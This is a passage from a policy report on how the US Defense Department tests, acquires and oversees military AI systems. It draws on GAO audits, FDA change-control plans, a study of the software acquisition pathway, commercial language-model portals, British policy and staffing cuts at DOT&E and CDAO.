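| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with DOT&E | 3 | Accepted in part |
| Navy | 3 | Two accepted in part, one refused |

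The Navy refused to require user agreements that set out how testers will keep collecting users' views, saying its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO did not consider this equivalent. The commitments behind the seven accepted recommendations are also weaker than they appear. For two of the three it accepted, the Air Force cited existing policy that GAO had already found inadequate. The department said its test policies could not require testers' input into acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its own rules.

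### A pre-agreed plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical AI. It had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, and manufacturers wanted to keep improving them without a new application each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit its future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts:

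- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, with sealed test data, pass marks, triggers for evaluation and a monitoring plan
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In a webinar, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer could retrain it to work faster if its accuracy stayed above an agreed level, but using it with a different dose of the imaging drug was outside the plan and needed a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the rules for lawyers, including when a change still requires a new submission.

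*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under such a plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans for signs of a serious lung disease, and its second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of them from the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, and the versions agreed on 290. The published scores imply that the new version was correct on eight of the other ten. That is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to show that the new version is better.

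The plan required only that the update be no more than ten percentage points worse. The drone would need a stricter margin, because a fall from 95% to 86% would nearly triple the number of vehicles it misses. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of 12 monthly updates lowered detection by one point, it would fall from 95% to 83%, while every version looked almost as good as the one before. Fibresolve's plan guards against this in a way an army could easily copy: it compares the update with the version that FDA originally authorised and holds the update to the original pass marks.

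The 300 patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, and the manufacturer had used the same group to win its original authorisation. The comparison is good evidence about the two versions, but it cannot show whether patients or scanners have changed since. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that separate draft FDA guidance covers monitoring for such changes.

The approach fits the drone's routine retraining well. The army would list the permitted changes, seal a test set and fix the pass marks before anyone knew how the next version would score. It fits less well elsewhere:

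- Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the Fibresolve patients, which helped to settle who had the disease. An army often cannot confirm what was under a net.
- A tumour does not study the software and disguise itself. The most urgent military update may answer a trick that nobody foresaw, so no plan would list it.
- The American law allows these plans for devices that remain safe and effective without any change. A drone that the enemy has learned to fool does not meet that condition.
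- Manufacturers have to describe each change specifically. A programme that rents a general-purpose language model cannot do that for a replacement it has not seen.

The FDA has not settled the last problem either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper on generative AI suggests re-benchmarking modified devices, which is closer to a new test than to a pre-agreed change. Manufacturers have also been slow to use the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

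A change plan also needs a reviewer who can reject it. The FDA can keep a device off the market, but the service that wants the drone's update would probably approve its own plan.

### Money, contracts and authority after fielding

Continuous testing can be part of the existing process, which already has the ranges, crews and sealed data needed. A separate AI authority would have to ask the same units for the same footage. But much of the existing process was designed to support a decision to buy, and integration will work only if funding, contracts and authority continue after that decision.

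Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on programmes for money and have little of their own to invest in tools. A programme that has already fielded its drone has little reason to pay people to search 75 hours of footage for missed tanks. The army could give the test agency a yearly sum for each model in service, which would also let whoever orders frequent updates see what they cost.

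Air Force testers also said that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The drone would receive 12 updates in that time. Its contract therefore has to require the contractor to deliver each new version's weights and training data automatically, and to keep the old version available for comparison. For a commercial language model, the department needs notice before the developer replaces it and enough time to run both versions. Advocates of a separate regime want a central team, which would help by negotiating those terms once for every programme.

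Authority is harder to extend to updates. DOT&E can hold up full production of a major weapon, but it has no similar power over later updates. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to support ways of returning to an earlier version, but this does not give them the authority to order a return. Someone outside the programme should be able to withdraw a version when its evidence expires or its scores fall, though a commander should be free to keep using it for a short, fixed period if the alternative is worse. Supporters of early fielding are right that much of the evidence has to come from use, but their approach needs the same money, data and power to withdraw versions.

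## Whether AI guidance reaches programmes and purchases

Testers get each new version of a model, its training data and the version it replaced only if the contract requires it. Programme staff usually write contracts and plans in a hurry, working from the documents their rules require. Integration therefore depends on whether those documents specify the AI evidence or leave staff to work out that they need it.

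### Two invented programmes on the software pathway

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (June 2026), Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University worked through the paperwork of the Pentagon's software pathway for two invented programmes.

The first, Targeting AI, combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, who makes the decision. It runs on computers near the front, where connections are intermittent. Lugo and Davis took its features from public descriptions of real programmes, including Maven. The second is a flight planner that contains no trained model. It calculates a fuel-saving route from weather, airspace restrictions and the aircraft's known performance, and staff check the route before a crew receives it.

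Lugo and Davis took both through the planning phase, in which a team writes its acquisition, test, cyber security and support strategies. They listed 20 documents that the team may have to consult, from the pathway's own instruction to service regulations and AI guidance, and asked whether these gave enough direction on five concerns. They scored a concern "explicit" if the team would find a direct order, a named role, a trigger for a decision or a list of required contents. They scored it "partial" if the guidance was relevant but too general for two teams to apply the same way, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

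The flight planner served as a control. If the guidance had been too vague for both programmes, the fault would have lain in the pathway as a whole. Lugo and Davis found it generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five concerns. For Targeting AI, only testing scored "explicit", and nothing scored "absent":

| Concern | Rating | What the team would find | What it would not find |
|---|---|---|---|
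| Data | Partial | Rules on protecting data and planning the rights to use it | Required contents on the data's origin, labelling and versions |
| Testing | Explicit | A compulsory test strategy, and CDAO advice on testing AI | The same advice in the pathway's own rules |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Security duties throughout the system's life | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
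| Lifecycle | Partial | Contract terms for monitoring and updates | Thresholds for drift, retraining and new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability and control | A required document or review that applies them |

The missing record in the third row could make it harder to find the cause of an accident. If Targeting AI began recommending empty farmyards as targets a week after an update, the cause might be a software bug, a batch of badly labelled pictures, data that an enemy had tampered with, or a fault in another company's component. An engineer who can trace the release back to its exact training data and settings can rule these out one by one. Without that record, the engineer may not even know which earlier version is safe to restore.

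The lifecycle gap is less dramatic but probably more common. Lugo and Davis worry that a team will treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update, because the pathway's core rules don't require the team to treat it differently. On oversight, they found no fixed point at which anyone must check, before development goes ahead, that an operator can really override the system.

### How firm the ratings are

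Only one of the two researchers assigned the ratings. The researchers say this work needed direct experience of defence acquisition, which only that one had. There was no second coder, so they report no measure of agreement between coders.

A second coder could easily have disagreed with these ratings. Lugo and Davis rated testing "explicit" because optional CDAO advice covered what the pathway's own rules left out. A coder who counted only binding text might have rated it "partial", which would have left Targeting AI with no explicit support. Lugo and Davis also thought that a White House budget office memo on buying AI explicitly supported monitoring and updates, but they rated the lifecycle concern lower because nobody had set thresholds for drift. A more generous coder might have rated it "explicit" because of the memo. The specific gaps in the table are therefore more useful than a score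 of one out of five.

Their list of principal documents also omits DoD Manual 5000.101, DOT&E's binding rules for testing AI on every pathway. The manual's data cards and retest plans make the gaps in data and lifecycle guidance smaller than the ratings suggest, at least for operational testing. But if a researcher who knows defence acquisition can leave the manual off such a list, a busy programme office could miss it too.

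September's instruction on accelerated mission software has since filled part of the lifecycle gap by requiring benchmarks and monitoring.

Lugo and Davis studied rules but not programmes, which is the biggest limit of their work. A good engineer on a real targeting AI might fill every gap in the rules without being told to, and a careless office might ignore an explicit order. Lugo and Davis acknowledge this and suggest comparing the rules with real contracts next.

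### The case for an AI sub-path

The software pathway already has two branches based on where the software runs, one for applications and one for software embedded in equipment. Lugo and Davis argue that Targeting AI is hard to buy because programmes must plan for data, retraining and oversight wherever the model runs, which this division does not address. They propose a third branch for AI-enabled programmes, with its own required contents and reviews.

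Where rules leave room for local judgement, a team can write its own measures of drift, triggers for retraining and conditions for returning to an earlier version, but only if it already knows that models drift. A team that doesn't know this will probably accept whatever the contractor proposes. Even if a team works out its own solution, other teams may never see it. The flight planner's team has the same freedom but needs it less, because ordinary software practice already covers most of what might go wrong.

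The new branch would add to documents that programmes already write:

- The data strategy would gain an annex on training and test data, covering matters such as origin, labelling and versions.
- The support strategy would have to state what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version and a new approval.
- The record linking data to weights, and the arrangements for human oversight, would become compulsory contents.

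This is integration with firmer rules. The same programme office would write the documents and the same official would approve them, and Lugo and Davis describe their proposals as improvements to the existing process. The main advantage is that a team would learn what AI requires when it chose its branch, before it had signed a contract.

The branch would not reach every system, because an AI model in a new fighter or a rapid prototype may be on a different pathway. Attaching the same annexes to every pathway would cover more systems but require changing more rules. A branch for AI also needs a definition of AI, and a programme could be left out by accident if a supplier does not disclose a model inside its product.

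Someone would still have to reject a poor annex, but a missing one would be obvious. This helps because a reviewer can spot an empty heading much faster than a bad training set.

### What ten real projects reported

For its October audit of responsible AI, GAO surveyed five military services and five defence agencies and commands, asking each about one project. GAO's examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

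The survey compared these projects with six tenets from a 2021 memo by the Deputy Secretary. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes them as mainly stressing oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were something the department had signalled people should implement, but "not a department instruction". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the answers:

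| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

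The first row does not show that the other six projects had matching requirements, because some officials may have been unsure. A project without such requirements could still be well tested. An army could require its model to find 90% of tanks in each kind of terrain, and test that thoroughly, without linking the requirement to any tenet. The answer is more worrying for integration than for any one weapon, because the tenets were four years old when GAO asked, and in four of ten projects they were still missing from the document that tells a contractor what to build.

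The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have been working on early-stage projects, as some of the ten were. But a programme has to settle some of the practical questions early, because adding a recorder to the drone or obtaining a right to the vendor's logs after fielding will cost more and may be impossible.

All but one of the components had at least begun to set up oversight bodies, but only seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Even the department's own coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and it still had no charter when GAO reported. Four components told GAO that in the meantime they had run into problems that collaboration would have eased. Air Force officials, for example, had struggled to learn what others were doing while they built their own oversight structure.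 The Marine Corps complained that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where staff do much of the most sensitive work.

Ten projects are enough to establish that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. If GAO had chosen its ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It did not, so even that wide range does not apply, and GAO warned readers not to generalise. Because the sample has one project per component, it also gives a small agency the same weight as the Army.

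The answers are also officials' accounts of their own work, given between June and August 2025. Five months after the survey closed, Hegseth's AI strategy ordered changes to the department's AI guidance, so a programme office that now wants to follow the tenets has to work out how much of them still applies. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for carrying out the tenets were unfinished.

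### Contracts signed before the requirements

Officials recall in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries their software development depended on. Nine years after Maven began, they were adding measures of model performance before awarding the next contracts.

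Some of what Maven's managers learned supports integration. They gave several vendors small contracts and tested the results before making larger commitments. They also put software engineers, testers and cyber specialists on the same teams. None of this needed a new authority. But Maven had years of money and attention in which to learn these practices, and a smaller programme would not have that experience.

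GAO examined 13 AI purchases, four of them by the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements. It chose the 13 for variety, so, like the ten projects in the survey, they are not a representative sample. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI and what rights to buy. Officials from the national standards institute told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, so each buyer has to devise its own.

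Buyers can easily overlook data rights because lacking them causes no problems at first. The federal disaster agency bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial pictures, and later found that it could not share the results with state governments because it had not obtained the necessary rights. A defence programme could make the same mistake with the data its testers need. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme managers and contracting officers on data rights, and still wanted more training.

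Buying through an existing shared contract saves months, but the buyer has to accept that contract's terms. The disaster agency bought a tool that drafts plans to protect communities this way, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. It then could not require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the award. Programmes that follow Hegseth's call for speed will often buy the same way, so the shared contract has to include testing terms before anyone orders from it.

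Some purchases include AI that nobody wrote requirements for. Another agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot that the vendor had offered as an extra. Nobody had specified what the chatbot should do, so a tester would have had nothing to test it against. The risk is small in a maintenance office, but a military planning tool might gain a similar extra through a routine upgrade, years after the software passed its tests.

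Programmes could address this by learning from each other, but none of the four buying agencies had a policy requiring staff to record lessons from AI purchases. Staff at the disaster agency had noticed that the damage model confused types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training pictures. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down for other buyers, and the agency extended the contract for another year.

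GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to record such lessons and send them to a shared government collection, and the Pentagon agreed. Lugo and Davis doubt that a collection is enough. They cite research on a space agency's software teams, where failures recurred because lessons stayed informal and had little connection with decisions. They propose that officials consider past lessons at fixed reviews in each programme. That seems the better design, because a manager who is short of time is more likely to answer a question at a review than to search a database.

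### Models rented from a vendor

This assumes a programme office that can write a requirement. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, is a harder case. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the portal passed that number in a single week in September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the choice of models widened at the end of August. Lugo and Davis caution that their findings may apply less to such services, because the department buys them through licences and shared platforms rather than through programmes that build and maintain a system.

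A supply sergeant might ask a model on the portal to turn mechanics' notes into a list of parts to order. The portal has managers, and somebody has approved the model for use, but no programme office has stated how accurate the parts lists must be, no test strategy covers them, and the sergeant may not have told anyone about the idea. One bad list might ground a truck. If a hundred units copied the method, the department would have a logistics system without having decided to buy one.

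Testers would also find that they had much less to work with:

| What testers need | A model built for a programme | A commercial model bought as a service |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | In the programme's documents | Often only in the user's head |
| Training data and weights | Available if the contract says so | Usually kept by the vendor |
| A fixed version to test | Changes when the programme accepts an update | May change when the vendor updates the service |
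| Secret test questions | Stay on government computers | Pass through the vendor's service |

The problem in the second row has already arisen. Bot Mutiny reported that an Air Force response to GAO's survey said industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Extending DOT&E's AI manual to generative models would not solve this problem by itself, because a programme manager cannot hand over training data that the vendor never supplied.

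The last row is easier to overlook. The White House memo advises agencies to test AI on data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles the data in real use. But when a tester sends a question to a hosted model, it goes to computers that the vendor may run. If the vendor keeps the question, it could end up in the training data for the next version, which would then score well because it had trained on the test question. A contract can prevent this. GAO describes a similar portal for civilian agencies, USAi, whose contracts limit how vendors can use what people type into it.

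The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Such tests can show whether the service protects the department's data, but not how often it will get the sergeant's parts list wrong. The testing also took much longer than the 30 days within which Hegseth wants the latest commercial models to enter service, so vendors' updates will have to go through a quicker process.

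A buyer can still learn a lot about a model by testing it without access to its internals. USAi's managers run each leading model through the same tests and repeat them over time, partly to see whether a new version justifies its higher price. The Pentagon could run such tests centrally for everyone on GenAI.mil and tell users which models had become worse at arithmetic or more likely to invent a source.

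General tests of this kind would not cover the parts list, and testing every task centrally would take too long. Suppose the portal offers three models and each vendor issues six versions a year. A test of 299 questions, enough to support a claim of 99% reliability if every answer is right, would produce 5,382 answers a year for a single task. An expert who took three minutes to mark each one would need 269 hours, or about seven working weeks. The department can do that for a few important tasks, but not for every task that two million people might think of.

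It could instead tie the rules to how people use an answer. No special test would be needed if a sergeant checked the parts list before ordering. If software placed the orders without anyone reading them, the unit would have to register the task, name an official responsible for it and show that the software passed a test on the unit's own examples. This would bring the riskier uses back into something like a programme, with a requirement and a test plan. It would also depend on units admitting when their staff had stopped checking the list.

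The rest depends on contract terms. The memo on buying AI already supports several that testers need, including independent evaluation and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. A department with two million users should have plenty of power to negotiate them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a type of agreement that is exempt from most of the standard purchasing rules. That gives the department more freedom to ask for unusual terms, but GAO has warned that it also risks reducing accountability and transparency.

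Renting also gives vendors some power over price. Under one proposal, software to help the Army's new XM-30 combat vehicle aim would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle a year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused the proposal and looked for cheaper licences. A service that had built its plans and training around one vendor's model would find it much harder to refuse that vendor's terms on price or testers' access.

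### Britain's attempt at integration

The British Ministry of Defence has committed more openly to integration. JSP 936 leaves the judgement to the people who already own a system's risks. A British team therefore has a clearer statement of who decides than Lugo and Davis found for human oversight in the American pathway.

The level of risk determines how many others review the decision, and the AI governance chain is brought in for major risks. This sensibly spares a scheduling tool the scrutiny given to a weapon, but it relies heavily on the risk rating. The team behind an unarmed surveillance drone might reasonably rate its model below major because the model only draws boxes on a screen, while an artillery crew that fires at what those boxes mark would rate it higher. Whoever sets the rating therefore needs to know how other units will use the drone's reports, and should review the rating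 when that use changes.

JSP 936's allowance for teams that cannot yet comply is a fair way to introduce a demanding policy. But it means two British programmes could both follow the policy when one has a sealed test set and the other has only a plan to get one.

The most visible result so far is the appointment of the Responsible AI Senior Officers, who issued a report in 2025, which was followed by a handbook for suppliers. A programme manager with doubts about a model now has someone to ask, and suppliers that know what evidence they will be asked for can collect it during development, when it is cheapest. But a handbook normally binds a supplier only where a contract repeats its terms, so British programmes face the same task as Maven's managers did.

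Appointing responsible-AI leads does not guarantee that guidance reaches a project's requirements. CDAO officials told GAO that naming leads in each component was among the first tasks the Pentagon finished. Years later, four of the ten projects in the survey still had no requirements that matched the tenets. The leads may have done good work elsewhere, and the projects might have been worse without them.

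Data on the systems would be better evidence. The ministry could count how many of its AI projects have an independent test set, how many have tested the model with its users, and how often a risk owner has delayed or restricted a system because the evidence was weak. It could also compare scores before fielding with scores in service. Some of this would have to stay secret, but totals would reveal little. If the ministry published even one refusal and the reasons for it, that would be stronger evidence that integration works than a complete list of senior officers.

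British teams that lack testers could also buy assurance from private firms, just as they already rely on a private company to run many of their ranges. The US Army does something similar through Project Linchpin, which includes a contract for test and evaluation services. A growing market would make skilled people easier to find, but buyers could not assume that they test well, because without agreed tests two firms can examine the same model in different ways and both call it assured. A ministry that hires a firm still has to specify the mission, get the vendor's permission to examine the model, and employ someone who can judge whether the firm's report is thorough.

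## Who has the staff and independence to do the testing

The Pentagon has lost many of the people who could judge such a report. At DOT&E, action officers each follow several weapon programmes and assess how well the services test them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that removed most of DOT&E's civilian posts and ended its support from outside analysts. The Pentagon's AI office has also lost staff, and now has a new supervisor and a new name. The Pentagon therefore cannot count on a well-staffed institution, whether it tests AI within existing test and evaluation or under a separate regime.

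### From 126 posts to 30, then 45

GAO reviewed the reorganisation between January and June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after Hegseth's memo and interviewed officials from DOT&E, the Deputy Secretary's office and the department's personnel service. They also read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the non-profit research centre that supplied DOT&E's outside analysts and kept its test data.

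The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The immediate loss of people was a little smaller, because only 106 of the 126 posts had anyone in them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The department later restored 15 posts, fewer than one in six of those it had removed:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
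|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The separate parts add up to only 89 posts for May 2025. The other 37 probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation eliminated. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, one covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

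DOT&E's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing, ended or merged, or because DOT&E had decided they no longer needed its attention, so staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. Even so, the workload rose from about two listed programmes for each authorised civilian post to nearly four, with 173 programmes and 45 posts. Action officers told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise.

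Oversight is thinnest for middle-tier programmes, where many AI projects could end up. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of about 110.

The action officers warned that weapons might now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Defense News points out that this is a risk, not a confirmed failure, because GAO identified no fielded weapon with a fault that testers had missed. The warning also comes from people who had just lost most of their colleagues. But GAO did not examine weapons in service, a year is a short time to find such a weapon, and unrecorded faults are hard to count.

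### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found functions in DOT&E that were redundant, non-essential or not required by statute. He said these functions made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly, and he expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the department added that the reorganization would return DOT&E to its "statutory intent as an oversight body" and place more trust in the services.

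The service agencies run most of the tests, so a large central staff can end up repeating their work. Jones's July 2025 think-piece, *After DOT&E*, presents the reorganisation as a way to reduce friction and concentrate on the core mission set in statute. The saving would be worthwhile if the lost work duplicated what the agencies already do.

The department has not shown that it was. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) in August, two members of Congress complained that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had also told DOT&E to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, and DOT&E had not done so by May. The letter also refers to the services reducing their own test capabilities. If they are, the department is relying more on service testers while there are fewer of them.

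The label "non-essential" also puts work on new methods at risk, because a programme can go ahead without anyone having worked out how to test a language model, but not without an approved test plan.

### Who looks after the AI manual

The lost directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies probably did much of the work behind DOT&E's manual on testing AI, though the public record does not prove it. The manual names only the Director's office as its origin, and Douglas Schmidt, then the Director, approved it. But IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* says that its support for the directorate included methods and guidance for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Three months before the manual came out, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) reported on research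 that seven organisations had done for the directorate. DOT&E's software and AI adviser was one of the sponsors.

The manual still formally belongs to the Director's office. DOT&E's *Leadership* lists deputies for air, naval, land and space warfare and for cyber assessment, but none for policy or emerging technologies. DOT&E does not appear to have said publicly who maintains the manual now, though someone may be doing so under another title.

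The manual still lacks its promised coverage of generative AI and reinforcement learning. To add it, someone has to follow methods that change every few months, agree the wording with the services and then explain it to testers. An action officer who oversees four weapon programmes will struggle to find the time.

The remaining deputies also have less standing than their predecessors, who were senior executives and ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. According to Defense News, DOT&E gave the deputies' work to action officers on top of their existing jobs, and the Director is trying to create proper supervisory posts for them. Their lower rank could matter when a tester has to tell a general that a trial was inadequate.

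### The missing test reports

DOT&E's website used to offer annual reports on major weapons going back to 2000, but by 31 July 2026 all the unclassified ones were gone. On 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). They also sent him 26 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. It is unclear whether the reports have since been restored.

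The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever the main report is restricted. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to have that version. The sentence they quote mentions Congress but not a website, so the department could remove the reports from public view and still comply with it.

The committees should still receive their copies, so the removal harms other readers more. Few published cases show how to test a military AI system with its users. A tester at an army range, a contractor or an allied government could have looked in the annual reports for a method to copy or a mistake to avoid. Public reports also make it more awkward for a Secretary to field a weapon that testers have criticised, because reporters can ask about the criticism.

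### Three of ten posts filled

The AI side had fewer staff to begin with. A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible-AI posts at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. GAO reported in October 2026 that only three had been filled by February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) contrasts this finding with the department's plans for AI. According to Bot Mutiny, CDAO told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the remaining posts while it restructured.

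The figure covers posts in one CDAO division, not everyone in the office who could test a model, and an ethicist is not a test engineer. But GAO describes that division's job as building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also removing policy barriers to its adoption. Other parts of CDAO were shrinking too. DefenseScoop found in the fiscal 2026 budget documents that the office's technology directorate "no longer exists", and reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff.

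The coordinating council went a long time without meeting, until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. GAO warned that the council could lapse again without a charter that sets members' duties and how often they meet. The department agreed to write the charter and to address the staffing.

A team this small could not run an approval gate for every AI project. If one specialist needed six weeks to review each project, reviewing all 378 that the department had counted would take 2,268 weeks, or about 50 years for one person working 45 weeks a year. Three people would need almost 17 years and ten would need five. If the gate covered only the riskiest tenth, ten people could finish in about six months, but three would need about 20 months, and many of the models would have changed by then.

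DOT&E could take on the same 38 riskiest projects, but its list would grow to 211 programmes, nearly five for each civilian post. It would also need staff who know how to examine an AI model.

### An office that keeps moving

The Pentagon has reorganised its AI office several times in eight years. The office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the chief information officer. CDAO replaced it in 2022 and reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this move "an effective demotion". By late November 2026 CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office.

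The Deputy Secretary said the 2025 move would connect AI research more closely with operations and speed up delivery. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, made the same argument in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Jack Shanahan, who ran the original centre, thought the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority".

The move makes independent testing harder, even if Mapes is right about speed. The Under Secretary, who also oversees developmental testing, is now responsible for both CDAO's AI projects and its advice on testing them. A CDAO tester who finds a serious fault therefore works for the official who is supposed to get the system into service, a conflict that DOT&E's Director does not have.

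Since the name changed, it has been hard to find out who works there. Vincent reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, and that an anonymous source said several senior posts were vacant. A programme manager who wants advice on a test plan may not know who to ask.

### Problems that a bigger budget would leave

Even if Congress restored all the lost posts, the department would still have to find people to fill them. GAO reported in 2023 that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that needed AI skills, and GAO's recommendations on this were still open in May 2026. DOT&E has called for the department to recruit, train and keep people with skills in AI, software and data.

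A good range engineer can plan a trial but may not think to check whether a drone's test set contains near-copies of its training images. A short course can teach the engineer to check, but finding the copies among two million images takes practice on real models.

A machine-learning specialist hired from a software company could find the copies in an afternoon but might never have run a trial with a fixed number of flying hours and an opposing force trying to spoil it. Someone new to the range might film every vehicle on ten flights in one clear week and wrongly count the 300 pictures as independent trials. Range engineers and AI specialists would probably learn fastest by working on the same test, which favours putting the specialists inside the existing agencies, where the two groups would meet every day.

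Extra staff would not settle which office has the final say. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in 2024 that other parts of the department did not clearly understand CDAO's role, because two of its founding documents were still drafts. The department has since issued a charter for CDAO. CNAS (2025) sensibly argues that many communities are responsible for safe military AI, but this does not resolve disagreements between them. If CDAO's experts recommend a new test after a model update, but the service's test agency considers the update minor and DOT&E does not oversee the programme, the programme manager will be tempted to take the cheaper advice.

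Secrecy makes both kinds of expertise harder to use. The most useful test images may be classified because they show an enemy's equipment or reveal how well a sensor works, and a specialist without a clearance cannot look at them. The department can pay for additional secure rooms, but people still have to wait for clearances. GAO found that DOT&E's action officers had less access to secure workspace after the reorganisation, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

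They also lost access to IDA's central store of test data for about two months when work on the support contract stopped. Such a gap might delay a report on a conventional vehicle, but with a trained model it could also stop testers from rerunning old scenes on a new version, so an update might go out without being compared with the previous version. GAO asked whether the department needs its own data store, which would at least prevent a contract dispute from cutting off access.

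Programme managers' incentives may be the hardest problem to solve with money. Suppose a manager with 18 months left in the job is considering a three-month test. The test would certainly delay the programme, and the delay would count against the manager. It has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious fault, but without the test any such fault would not appear for two years, when someone else would be in charge. The army would benefit from the test, but the manager would lose by running it even if it were free.

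The department could judge managers partly on how their systems perform two years after fielding. That would help, though the evidence would come too late to affect some promotions. The department could also let someone outside the programme order the test, which is the strongest reason for independence under either arrangement.

### What survives an impatient Secretary

The law still lets DOT&E's Director refuse a test plan or hold up full production, but it did not stop Hegseth from removing most of the staff who help the Director use those powers. Without them, the Director may not notice what is wrong with a plan.

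An independent Director is also free to do less. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that Amy Henninger, now the Director, declined at her confirmation hearing to promise to keep honouring congressional requests to oversee particular programmes. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation* reports that she wanted to combine developmental and operational testing and automate more of the work. Automation would help a small staff keep up with monthly updates, but people would still have to choose the hard test cases and investigate strange results.

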